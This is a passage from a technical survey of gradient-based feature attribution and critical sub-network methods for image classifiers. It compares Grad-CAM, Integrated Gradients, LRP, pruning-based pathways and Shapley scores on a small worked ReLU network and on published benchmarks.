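| Vision transformer | 0.222 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.041 |

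A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them through a mechanism called attention. Grad-CAM had the largest gap on both of the last two networks, and on ResNet-50 it halved the expected frequency. Without smoothing, the softplus network's frequency was nearly as low as half the ReLU network's, so one way to avoid the trade-off is to train a smoother network, though this helps only people who can choose the network before they need to explain it.

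The proxy for the gap deserves less trust than the experiment on corners. Expected frequency does not change when a map is shifted, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage, but this means that a map shifted onto the wrong part of the picture would have no gap. Guided backpropagation had a gap of 0.000 on both the softplus network and the vision transformer, although it failed the weight randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. The plain gradient has no gap by definition, even where saturation makes it useless as a measure of contribution. A small gap therefore does not establish that a map is faithful, though a large one suggests that the map has departed from the gradient.

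Mehrpanah and colleagues describe using a sub-network as one way to build a surrogate, with Grad-CAM as their example. A restricted gradient is likewise the gradient of something other than the whole network, so a cleaner map alone is not a reason to prefer it.

### Comparisons on current networks

On the two worked examples the methods compare as follows, with zero as the baseline wherever one is needed:

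| Method | Small network at (2, 1) | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient times input | (2, 1) | 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated Gradients | (2, 1) | 1 | 20 to 300 of each |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.32 | about (1.08, 0.76) | about 0 | about 50 of each |
| ε-LRP | (2, 1) | 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DeepLIFT | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 forward, 1 backward |
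| Grad-CAM | (2, 1), at the first hidden layer | 0, with x as the feature map | 1 forward, part of 1 backward |

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) ran insertion and deletion tests on six classifiers using real images. Integrated Gradients beat SmoothGrad on both tests for all six. On ResNet-101, for example, the insertion score was 0.40 for Integrated Gradients and 0.18 for SmoothGrad. Smilkov and colleagues had preferred SmoothGrad when judging the attribution maps by eye. The different result is not very surprising, because removing and revealing pixels measures how much they contribute to the output, while SmoothGrad averages how sensitive the output is to them.

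IDGI, a variant of Integrated Gradients, beat the original, again on both tests for all six networks. It divides the change in output at each step along the path among the features in proportion to their squared gradients. Myana and colleagues' new method passes the squared gradients through a softmax, which turns them into positive shares that sum to 1. The shares stay nearly equal unless some gradients stand out. The method performed about as well as IDGI on these tests, and far better on a test of how much the map changed after an imperceptible change to the image.

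On the small network, however, both variants give (1.5, 1.5), because the two gradients are equal all along the path and neither variant takes the size of the inputs into account. These values match the effects of the two removals less well than (2, 1) does. The variants probably score well on photographs because they suppress noise in the ranking of pixels, not because they measure contributions more accurately.

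Other comparisons rank the methods differently. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) ran a deletion test on ResNet-18 using only pixels whose importance was guaranteed to be stable under small changes to the image. When attributions were computed at the input layer, LRP and the masking method RISE caused the largest initial drop in confidence, and Grad-CAM caused the smallest. At the final layer, most methods changed the prediction after a single deletion step.

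In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, including convolutional networks and several types of transformer, and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. Grad-CAM and its relatives scored highest on most networks when the test was whether the map's peak fell inside a box around the object. Testing against exact object outlines showed that much of this lead came from how easy the box test is to pass. One of the two faithfulness measures, a correlation between attribution scores and changes in output, barely separated the methods. A claim that a restricted gradient beats "the gradient" is therefore hard to assess without knowing the network, the test and the full-network method used for comparison.

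### The backward pass as a game

All these methods pass a quantity backward through the same connections but divide it differently at each neuron. *Playing the Network Backward* (May 2026) describes them in one framework by treating the backward pass as a game between two players. The game starts at the output and moves back one layer at a time. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues, and at an inactive neuron the best choice is to stop. The turn stays with the same player across a positive weight and passes to the opponent across a negative one. Each input feature ends up with one total per player, the sum of the weighted routes that arrive there on that player's turn.

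The first theorem is that the gradient equals the difference between the two totals. In the small network at (4, 1), the routes from the output to x2 through g1 and g2 have weights 1 and −1.5. The totals for x2 are therefore 1 and 1.5, and the gradient is −0.5. The ordinary backward pass computes only this difference, so an input with two strong opposing effects can have the same gradient as one with a single weak effect. A second game, in which the players choose among the neurons below at random in proportion to their contributions, reproduces the whole αβ family of LRP rules.

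Because the framework describes routes as well as final scores, it can compare two backward passes directly. The Hellinger distance is 0 if two networks distribute their routes identically and 1 if they share none. When the researchers randomised weights layer by layer, as in the test of Adebayo and colleagues, this distance rose sharply at the first randomised layer. The maps changed less. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the basic LRP-type map kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original after full randomisation. Across images, map similarity barely predicted route similarity. Two similar maps can therefore come from very different calculations, so the map alone is a poor guide to which part of the network produced it.

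The framework also suggests new methods. A temperature setting controls how the second game spreads its routes: at 1 it gives the standard LRP rule, and at lower values it concentrates them on the strongest pathways. This is a gradual version of restricting attribution to a sub-network. The benchmark used 565 test images on ViT-B/16, after a search over 2,021 settings of all the methods on 50 other images. These are some of the results, where localisation is the share of the attribution inside the object's outline, and pixel flipping is a deletion test over the first 20% of removals:

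| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 |
| AttnLRP, an LRP variant for transformers | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| Routing game, temperature 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| Routing game, tuned for localisation (temperature 0.4) | 0.711 | 7.48 |

The tuned version placed more of its attribution on the object than any other method, and it kept its lead in localisation on a second dataset without further tuning. But it did worse than the standard setting on pixel flipping, and its maps were over four times as sensitive to small changes in the input. Even the version tuned for faithfulness scored only 6.78 on pixel flipping, behind AttnLRP.

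The tuned version changed other settings besides the temperature, so the table does not isolate the effect of concentrating on the strongest pathways. When the researchers varied only the temperature and kept the other tuned settings, localisation fell steadily from 0.723 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.461 at a temperature of 1, while the faithfulness scores showed no steady trend. Concentrating on the strongest pathways reliably moved the map onto the object, but it also removed background that the network may have been using.

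## What makes a sub-network critical to an output

The routing game in the last section favoured the strongest pathways, measuring strength by each neuron's share of the signal arriving at the neuron above, and another measure would have picked other pathways. Anyone who restricts a gradient to a sub-network must first choose how to select that sub-network, and researchers have mostly relied on two criteria. Under preservation, a sub-network is critical if removing everything else leaves the output unchanged. Under contribution, every neuron receives a score for how much it mattered to the output, and the neurons with the highest scores form the critical sub-network. In ReLU networks the two criteria can lead to very different sub-networks, even though neurons that did not matter would seem safe to remove.

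### Preserving the output

The preservation criterion comes from pruning, the practice of deleting parts of a trained network to make it smaller and faster. Engineers who prune want one reduced network for all inputs, whereas an explanation needs a separate search for each input x. Khakzar and colleagues write the search as

minimise L(Φ(x), Φ(x; m ⊙ a)) over masks m with ‖m‖₀ ≤ κ

Here Φ is the network, a lists the activations of all its neurons, and the mask m is 1 for each neuron to keep and 0 for each neuron to remove. The product m ⊙ a sets the removed activations to zero, L measures how much the output has changed, and κ is the largest number of neurons allowed. The critical sub-network is the one found at the smallest κ that preserves the output.

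A network of N neurons has 2^N masks, so the search has to be approximate. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, replaced the ones and zeros with adjustable gates. Their method, Distillation Guided Routing, attaches one gate λ to each channel of each layer and multiplies the whole channel by it. For a single image it minimises

−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ + γ · Σₖ λₖ, with every λₖ ≥ 0

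where pᵢ is the original network's probability for class i and qᵢ is the gated network's. The first term is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The second is a sparsity penalty. It charges the same price per unit of gate however small the gate already is, so it pushes unneeded gates all the way to zero. The procedure is short:

1. Set every gate to 1, which leaves the network as it was.
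2. Compute the loss on the image, move the gates one step of gradient descent, and clip them to the range from 0 to 10. The weights never change.
3. Repeat for 30 steps, with γ = 0.05, a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9.
4. Among the steps at which the gated network still predicted the original class, keep the gates with the lowest loss. If there were none, reset every gate to 1.

The method preserves the network's prediction whether it is right or wrong, so it needs no correct label. Wang and colleagues applied it to VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and, in their supplementary material, to ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older convolutional classifier. For comparison, they pruned greedily, repeatedly removing the 2% of channels with the smallest activations until the prediction changed.

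| Network | Channels kept by routing | Channels kept by greedy pruning | Top-5 accuracy, full network | Top-5 accuracy, routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 22.43% | 88.13% | 78.65% | 77.21% |
| VGG-16 | 13.51% | 88.77% | 89.99% | 88.54% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.02% | 72.32% | 92.58% | 89.14% |

The sub-network has the same top-1 accuracy as the full network by construction. On VGG-16 its sparsity, the share of channels left out, is about 86%, far higher than the greedy baseline's.

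Wang and colleagues then tested the selected channels by ablation. Switching off the 1% of critical channels with the largest gates, which is 0.13% of all the channels in VGG-16, lowered top-1 accuracy by 33.84%. Switching off all the critical channels brought accuracy close to zero. They also used the gates to describe how the network had processed an image. A classifier given only the gate values could distinguish ordinary photographs from adversarial ones, which carry small changes designed to cause a mistake. With one training image per class, it scored 0.905 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.847 for an earlier detector. The gates therefore hold information about the input, but this does not show that the open gates mark what the network relied on. Gate values could differ reliably between the two kinds of image without accurately describing how the network processed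 either.

Learning gates for every image is also laborious. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) criticises this step and instead extracts a path of neurons and connections for each image. The method is based on an analogy with path profiling, in which a compiler records the sequences of instructions that a program runs most often.

### How pruning can wake a dead neuron

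The small network has only 16 masks, so one can check them all. At the input (2, 1) the intact network has h1 = 2, h2 = 1, g1 = 3, g2 = 0 and y = 3. These are some of the sub-networks:

| Neurons kept | g1 | g2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2, g1 | 3 | removed | 3 |
| h1, g1, g2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| h1, g1 | 2 | removed | 2 |
| h2, g1, g2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h1, h2, g2 | removed | 0 | 0 |

The smallest sets of neurons that keep the output at 3 have three neurons, and there are two such sets. The set {h1, h2, g1} contains exactly the neurons that were active. The set {h1, g1, g2} leaves out h2, which was active, and includes g2, which was inactive. Like removing x2 earlier, removing h2 lowers g1 by 1 and activates g2, which adds 1 to the output, so y stays at exactly 3.

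The pruning objective scores these two sub-networks equally, since each preserves the output exactly with the same number of neurons. The second shows that the network could have reached 3 without h2, but not how it reached 3 on this input. Ablation would not have exposed the problem either, because switching off h1, g1 and g2 together in the intact network takes the output to 0, as it should for a critical set.

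Gates add another source of error. Wang and colleagues let them exceed 1 so that the remaining channels can compensate for the removed ones. If each neuron in the small network has its own gate, h1 and g1 can produce an output of 3 by themselves with gates of about 1.22 each. These gates total 2.45, which is less than the total of 3 for either set in the table. The result is even sparser, but h1 is now compensating for the missing h2.

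### A pruner built to find the wrong neurons

Khakzar and colleagues showed how far this can go in a full-sized network by writing a pruning algorithm with a deliberate fault. It scores each neuron by |activation × gradient|, which estimates how much the output would change without that neuron. It then removes the lowest-scoring neuron that is still active, recomputes all the scores, and repeats until few enough neurons remain. The fault is that it skips dead neurons, which an ordinary pruner of this type would remove first because they score 0.

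In the small network, the initial scores are 3 for g1, 2 for h1, 1 for h2 and 0 for g2. The pruning algorithm skips g2 and removes h2, which activates g2, and it ends with {h1, g1, g2}. When the same procedure was run on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images at 90% sparsity, about 69% of the neurons it kept had been dead in the original network.

That figure shows that the objective tolerates such solutions. It is no estimate of what normal pruning does, because the algorithm was looking for them. A fairer test is Distillation Guided Routing with its gates started at 1, as published, and there about 8% of the selected neurons had originally been dead. (In Khakzar and colleagues' formula every neuron has its own gate, whereas Wang and colleagues use one per channel, so the percentage may not carry over exactly.)

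The starting value of the gates matters because it affects which neurons are active. When all gates start at 1, every dead neuron is still dead, so the optimisation starts with the neurons that the input activated. A dead neuron's activation is zero, and multiplying it by a gate still gives zero. The prediction therefore has no effect on that gate, and only the penalty changes it, by lowering it. The optimisation can still come to use dead neurons, because the penalty works slowly. With the published settings and the usual momentum rule, a gate affected only by the penalty takes 29 of the 30 steps to fall from 1 to 0. During that time, closing other gates could make the dead neuron active.

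Random starting values remove even this protection. Khakzar and colleagues drew them uniformly between 0 and 1 and found that the selected neurons drifted much further from the originally active ones. The small network suggests why. In it, g2 is active whenever the gate on h2 is less than two thirds of the gate on h1, which is true of one random start in three before any optimisation. Wang and colleagues did not discuss their choice of 1 as the starting value, but it probably explains much of why their paths looked meaningful.

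Khakzar and colleagues made two further observations that support this reading. Their poster reports that different pruning methods select sub-networks that do not overlap, so many sub-networks must satisfy the objective. They also generated images that maximise the output of a network restricted to each selection. For a photograph of figs, with 98% of the neurons left out, selections based on contribution recovered the figs. Most of the pruned selections produced something like noise, and routing with gates started at 1 was again the exception. Example images are weak evidence, but these agree with the counts of dead neurons.

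### Ranking neurons by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues' alternative is to score the neurons in the intact network and keep the top ones. Nothing is removed during the scoring, so no dead neuron gets the chance to wake. They use two scores. NeuronMCT, for "marginal contribution Taylor", is the score that their faulty pruner used, calculated once:

c = |a · ∂Φ/∂a|

This is gradient times input with a hidden neuron in place of the input feature, and one forward and one backward pass give it for every neuron at once. NeuronIntGrad applies Integrated Gradients to the neurons of a layer, with zero activation as the baseline:

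c = a · ∫₀¹ ∂Φ/∂a evaluated with the layer's activations scaled by α, dα

All the activations of the layer must shrink together for the scores to satisfy completeness. If only one neuron's activation shrank while the others stayed fixed, the integral would equal the effect of ablating that neuron. Khakzar and colleagues used 50 steps for the integral.

At (2, 1), both methods assign a score of 3 to g1, 2 to h1, 1 to h2 and 0 to g2. Keeping the three highest-scoring neurons therefore gives {g1, h1, h2}, the sub-network active for this input. Any cut-off above zero excludes dead neurons.

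The ranking covers the whole network, with no quota for each layer. Khakzar and colleagues justify this by completeness, because each layer's signed scores add up to a difference in the same output. But a narrow layer divides its total among fewer neurons, which gives it an advantage. The rule also does not guarantee that the selected neurons connect. If the small network can keep only one neuron, the rule selects g1, which leaves no route back to the input.

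*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes two faults that the activation-times-gradient score shares with gradient times input, saturation and overshooting. It proposes conductance, the part of the Integrated Gradients attribution that flows through a given hidden neuron as the input moves from the baseline to its actual value. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) proved that a neuron's total conductance equals Integrated Gradients computed on the hidden layer along the path the activations trace as the input moves. NeuronIntGrad scales the activations in a straight line instead. The two paths coincide in a ReLU network without biases when the baseline is zero.

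Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the scores with ablation on 100 ImageNet images, using the ten highest-scoring filters for each image (a filter produces one channel). The correlation with the drop in the class score was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for the activation alone. However, they warn that removing filters one at a time is almost the same as taking a gradient in one large step, so the test favours activation times gradient. It does clearly show that a large activation is a poor sign of importance. In a separate test, removing an average of 3.7 of the network's 5,484 filters, in order of conductance, changed the prediction.

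The difference between local and integrated scores grows when one removes many neurons at once. Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022), in *SInGE*, pruned ResNet-56, a classifier with 93.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They scored each neuron by its weights and gradients over a batch of images, either at the current weights or summed while the weights shrank towards zero. With 85% of the parameters removed and no retraining, accuracy was 90.28% under the local score and 92.80% under the integrated one. With 90% removed, accuracy was 10% under the local score, no better than guessing, and 85.38% under the integrated one. The gradients of some neurons rose steeply as their weights shrank, which a single measurement at the current weights cannot detect. NeuronMCT has the same limitation, although the experiment concerns weights and whole datasets, not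 the activations for one image.

### Neurons that count against the output

A ReLU activation is never negative, but an active neuron can still lower the output. NeuronMCT ranks neurons by the absolute value of their contribution, so a neuron that lowers the output ranks as high as one that raises it by the same amount. NeuronIntGrad ranks by signed value, so every neuron that lowers the output ranks below the dead neurons, which contribute nothing.

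At (2, 1) no neuron has a negative score, so the two rules agree. They disagree at (3.5, 1), where the output is 4.75, because g2 is now active and h2 subtracts more from the output through g2 than it adds through g1.

| Neuron | Activation | Activation × gradient | Rank in NeuronMCT | Rank in NeuronIntGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3.5 | 5.25 | 1 | 1 |
| g1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 2 |
| h2 | 1 | −0.5 | 3 | 4 |
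| g2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 3 |

When limited to three neurons, NeuronMCT keeps h2 and drops g2, while NeuronIntGrad does the opposite. Both choices are valid because absolute and signed rankings answer different questions. An explanation of what determined the output should include h2, since the output would have been 5.25 without it. If the question is only what supported the output, h2 can be left out, but the selection then covers only the evidence on one side.

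Opposing neurons are common in real networks. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to the hidden layers of ResNet-50 for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and separated each channel's positive and negative contributions. In early layers the two were strongly correlated in size, so a channel that supported the prediction heavily at some positions usually opposed it heavily at others. The correlation weakened with depth. A signed ranking would therefore discard a lot of influence in early layers. This fits Khakzar and colleagues' finding that the neurons selected by NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad on VGG-16 differed mainly in the early layers and overlapped more in later ones.

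A single signed score can also hide opposing effects within one neuron. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) divides the Integrated Gradients attribution among individual routes from input to output, so that adding up the routes through a neuron gives its conductance. In a small network for handwritten digits, one neuron in the first hidden layer was highly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". Some of its 16,384 onward routes raised the score and others lowered it. Both groups were about as strong as for the digits where the neuron had a large net effect, but for "3" they cancelled.

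Neither of Khakzar and colleagues' rules would select such a neuron. Removing all its routes together does little harm to the output, but keeping the neuron and dropping only some of the neurons above it can do more. For example, in the small network at (4, 1), h2 lowers the output only because its negative route through g2 outweighs its positive route through g1. In a sub-network without g2, h2 would appear to raise the output. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) computes a joint Integrated Gradients score for a set of neurons in different layers instead of scoring each neuron in isolation.

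### Three scores for the same two neurons

Even for the two neurons h1 and h2 at (2, 1), reasonable definitions of contribution give different numbers. Ablation and Integrated Gradients have already appeared. The other common definition is the Shapley value, which Khakzar and colleagues take as the ideal that NeuronIntGrad approximates. It divides a joint reward among n players:

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

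Here the players are neurons, and v(S) is the output when only the neurons in S are present. The bracket weights each set so that the sum equals an average over all the orders in which the neurons could join. For h1 and h2, the values are v(none) = 0, v(h1) = 3, v(h2) = 1 and v(both) = 3. These match the values for the two inputs in the last section, so the scores are again 2.5 and 0.5.

| Score | h1 | h2 | Sum | What it measures |
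|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 2 | 0 | 2 | The fall in output when only this neuron goes |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 1 | 3 | The output gained through this neuron while both grow from zero in proportion |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | The output this neuron adds on average when neurons join whole, in random order |

The methods disagree only because of g2, which activates when h1 is present and h2 is small. g2 stays inactive along the whole Integrated Gradients path, but ablating h2 activates it. The Shapley value averages over two orders, and g2 activates in only one of them, so the Shapley score for h2 lies halfway between the other two scores.

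Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, explain how the last two scores are related. Suppose each neuron joins in several small portions instead of all at once, with the portions of both neurons in random order. With two portions each, the Shapley values on the small network become about (2.42, 0.58). As the portions shrink, the random orders follow the straight line more closely, and the scores approach the (2, 1) of Integrated Gradients. It is therefore slightly inaccurate to call Integrated Gradients an approximation of the original Shapley value, since it is the limit of Shapley values for a different game, in which neurons join in portions.

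All three scores rank h1 above h2, so a rule that keeps only one of the two keeps h1 whichever score it uses. Whether h2 counts as critical at all depends on the score. (2, 1) seems the best of the three for explaining how the network computed this particular output, because it describes the active neurons without using g2. For predicting the effect of removing h2, ablation is right by definition and the other two scores are wrong.

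The Shapley value is the only way to divide a total among players that satisfies a short list of conditions. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, require that a neuron gets zero if it never changes the result, that interchangeable neurons get equal scores, that scores for two performance measures can be added, and that all the scores sum to the total. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that this uniqueness is more limited than it seems, because people still have to decide what it means for a player to be absent. The scores also depend on which neurons are players. Khakzar and colleagues prove that a dead neuron has a Shapley value of zero, but their game includes only the neurons of a single layer, with that layer's activations fixed. If all four neurons of the small network are players, g2 adds 1 to the output whenever h1 is present and h2 is not. The Shapley values are then 7/6 for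 h1, 3/2 for g1, and 1/6 each for h2 and g2, even though h2 is live and g2 is dead.

Whether to exclude dead neurons depends on what is being explained. An explanation of the computation that took place should leave them out of the sub-network, as the single-layer game does. A game with players in every layer also includes computations that would take place if some neurons were removed.

### One input, one class or one task

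Everything so far concerned a single input. Other researchers look for neurons that are critical to a class, such as all pictures of cats, or to a whole task, such as image classification. Researchers often use the terms "critical path" and "critical neurons" at all three levels, but a sub-network that is critical at one level may not be critical at another.

Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, identified the filters critical to each class in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. They multiplied each filter's average activation on images of a class by the size of the gradient of the class score, and kept the top 10% of filters in each of the last six convolutional layers. They left the earlier layers whole because filters there detect edges and colours that every class needs. Without retraining, the reduced networks recognised 98.6% of the images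 of their own class and wrongly accepted 11.0% of the others. With ten equally common classes, nine images in ten belong to the others, so about half of the images such a network accepts would be from the wrong class. The kept filters are better at supporting a class than at ruling it out, possibly because they were chosen by how strongly they respond to that class.

Melander and colleagues use signed contributions for a similar purpose. They look for groups of channels that tend to contribute together across images and match these groups to classes. For the class "black widow", removing about 2% of the channels in a layer greatly reduced accuracy on that class and barely affected the others. A network with only the selected channels could recognise little besides black widows. Groups found from contributions worked better than groups found from activations. Averaged scores can also reveal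 what is typical of a class. Dhamdhere and colleagues trained small classifiers on five filters, in four tasks with five classes each. Accuracy was 69% when they chose the filters by conductance, 57% with activation times gradient and 47% with activation alone.

*NeuCEPT* (2022) uses a third criterion, mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It runs many inputs of a class through the network and looks in each layer for the set of neurons whose activations are most informative about the prediction. This criterion has no meaning for a single input, because a fixed activation and a fixed output leave no uncertainty to reduce. It can also select neurons that are informative about the prediction but did not cause it.

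Ghorbani and Zou studied a whole task instead of individual classes, computing Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of the image classifier Inception-v3 with ImageNet accuracy as the output. They removed a filter by fixing it at its average activation instead of zero, so that later layers would still receive signals of a normal size. The number of runs needed for exact values grows exponentially with the number of filters, so they sampled random orders and stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty cut it to 8%, while removing twenty random filters did not change it.

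Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters critical to single classes, excluding those that mattered most to overall accuracy. Removing the top ten such filters for "carousel" lowered accuracy on that class to 20%, compared with 64% when they removed ten chosen by conductance. This result does not show that conductance is a poor score for a single image, which is what it was designed for. The comparison used a removal test, which is closer to the game Ghorbani and Zou use to score filters than to conductance.

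Their results also show that which filters are critical depends on the behaviour being measured. When they replaced accuracy with a measure of how easily an adversary could fool the network, the new ranking of filters had a correlation of only 0.3 with the old one. In a network that predicted gender from faces, they valued filters by their effect on accuracy on a test set balanced by gender and race, then switched off those with the most negative values. This raised accuracy on black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%. A rule that keeps only positive contributors would not have identified these filters, or would have removed them without any record of their effect.

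Preservation can also be defined at the level of a task. *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, 2023) describes a software library that learns a mask over a transformer's weights or neurons, with a penalty on the number kept, until only the parts needed for a given computation remain. Much of the research on circuits in transformers is also about which parts a computation needs.

None of these larger sub-networks can replace one selected for the input being explained. In the small network, g2 is active whenever x1 is more than three times x2, so it might be essential across many inputs, and a task-level criterion would then be right to keep it. But g2 is inactive at (2, 1), and an explanation of the output there would describe other inputs if it included g2.

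## Gradients through a pruned or frozen sub-network

After ranking the neurons, a method has to set the ones it leaves out to some value before it can take a gradient through the rest. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) pruned these neurons by setting them to zero, and called their method PruneGrad. In their 2021 work on critical pathways, Khakzar and colleagues instead froze them at their values for the original input, and called the result the pathway gradient. The two methods can give different attributions even when they leave out the same neurons.

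### PruneGrad

PruneGrad works as follows:

1. Run the network on the input and record every neuron's activation.
2. Run one backward pass to get the gradient of the output with respect to every neuron. Score each neuron by |activation × gradient|, the score later named NeuronMCT.
3. Sort the scores and set the lowest-scoring neurons to zero, up to a chosen sparsity.
4. Run the input through the pruned network and take the gradient of its output with respect to the input. That gradient is the attribution.

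The method scores each position in a channel separately, so it can keep a channel in one part of an image and remove it elsewhere.

The stated aim is the pruning objective from the last section, and two approximations turn that search into a sort. The effect of removing many neurons becomes the sum of the effects of removing each alone, and |activation × gradient| stands in for each of those effects. (The paper uses the symbol κ for the number of neurons kept, the number removed and the allowed change in output, so its formulas need careful reading.)

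In the small network at (2, 1), h2 has a score of 1, but removing it alone would activate g2 and leave the output at 3. PruneGrad removes neurons in order of increasing score, so it removes g2, which has a score of 0, before h2. Removing h2 then lowers the output from 3 to 2, a drop equal to h2's score. The remaining neurons are h1 and g1, and the gradient through them is (1, 0).

PruneGrad therefore aims to preserve the network's output, but it chooses which neurons to keep by their contribution. It uses the same score as the deliberately faulty pruner in the last section, but avoids that pruner's error by removing dead neurons first.

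Khakzar and colleagues justify using the pruned network's gradient by considering which small change to an image would raise the output most. For a small enough change, the best choice is a step along the gradient. In the full network, searching for such changes tends to produce adversarial patterns that people can't interpret, partly because the changes can activate neurons for features that aren't in the image. Pruning removes those neurons, so the change has to act through features that are present. They tested the approximation by replacing the gradient with a 20-step search for the best change, and the two versions performed about equally well on their benchmarks. They accept that the result doesn't measure how sensitive the original network is to small changes.

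A variant called PruneGrad-Mid stops the backward pass at an intermediate layer and sums the absolute gradients across channels at each position. Like Grad-CAM, it produces a coarse map.

### The pathway gradient

Freezing replaces each neuron outside the pathway with a constant equal to its activation for the input being explained. If the pathway in the small network consists of h1 and g1, then h2 stays at 1 and g2 at 0, and the frozen network is

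ŷ(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) + 1) + 0.5·0

At (2, 1) its output is 3, the same as the original's. Its gradient is (1, 0), because x2 no longer appears in the formula.

Nobody has to build this second network to compute its gradient. In an ordinary backward pass, the gradient δⱼ at the pre-activation zⱼ of neuron j is

δⱼ = [zⱼ > 0] · Σₖ wⱼₖ · δₖ

The bracket is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not, k runs over the neurons above, and wⱼₖ is the weight from j to k. Write eⱼ = 1 for neurons in the pathway and eⱼ = 0 for the others. The frozen network's backward pass is then

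δⱼ = eⱼ · [zⱼ > 0] · Σₖ wⱼₖ · δₖ

The two formulas differ only in eⱼ, for two reasons. Replacing a neuron with its own value leaves every later pre-activation as it was at x, so every ReLU keeps its slope. A constant has a derivative of zero, so no gradient passes through a frozen neuron. Freezing therefore gives the same gradient as running the original network forward unchanged and multiplying the gradient by zero at the excluded neurons in the backward pass. This is the restricted gradient that the first section defined as a sum over routes.

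Other methods use the same technique. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026), a paper on networks that process graphs, writes a node's activation as a mixture of the activation and a constant copy of it. The mixture has the same value as the original, but the gradient passing through it is multiplied by a factor α. Setting α to 0 outside the chosen part of the graph freezes the activations there, while a value between 0 and 1 only weakens their influence. With α = 0.5 at h2, for example, the gradient of the small network would be (1, 0.5). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also controls the gradient on the backward pass, to separate the direct effect of one component on another from effects that go through components in between.

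### When pruning and freezing disagree

The table compares the two treatments at (2, 1).

| Treatment | g1 | g2 | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Freeze h2 and g2 | 3 | held at 0 | 3 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Prune h2 and g2 | 2 | removed | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Freeze h2 only | 3 | 0 | 3 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Prune h2 only | 2 | 2 | 3 | (1.5, 0) | (3, 0) |

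Pruning h2 alone activates g2, which adds 0.5 to the gradient for x1. The output is still 3, and gradient times input still sums to 3, so neither value shows that a third of the credit now goes through g2, which was off before pruning. Freezing h2 alone cannot activate g2, because g2 still receives the −3 that kept it off.

PruneGrad would avoid this mistake here because it removes g2 before h2. More generally, pruning cannot activate dead neurons once the sparsity is high enough to remove them all.

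Pruning can still switch off a surviving neuron. Take a neuron with a bias of −3 that receives 1 from one lower neuron and 0.3 from each of ten others. Its pre-activation is 1 + 3 − 3 = 1. If it feeds the output with a weight of 1, it and its strongest input each score 1, while the ten weaker inputs score 0.3 each. With a cut-off between 0.3 and 1, pruning removes the ten weaker inputs and lowers the pre-activation to −2. The neuron switches off and passes no gradient, even though it ranks at the top. Freezing leaves the ten inputs in place, so the gradient with respect to the strongest input is 1. PruneGrad and the pathway gradient can therefore give different maps from the same ranking. This becomes more likely as a neuron depends on more small inputs.

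Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, prune in a way that tries to keep the activations where they were. They remove individual weights instead of neurons. For each layer, they record the inputs X and outputs Y of the original network and look for a sparse weight matrix W̃ that minimises

‖W̃X − Y‖²

The remaining weights can change to compensate for the removed ones. Each layer must match its original activations regardless of what the sparse versions of the other layers do. Any attribution method can then run on the resulting sparse network.

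Different weights can produce the same activations but different attributions. If (2, 1) is the only input to match, the weights of g1 could change from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0) or (0, 3), since all three give a pre-activation of 3. The gradient through g1 would then be (1.5, 0) or (0, 3), so all the credit could go to either input. Moakhar and colleagues narrow the choice by matching each layer on a batch of altered copies of the image, with random crops, changed colours and masked sections. Weights that reproduce a total by coincidence on one image are less likely to do so on many. Freezing does not need this step because it leaves the weights unchanged.

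### What the restricted scores add up to

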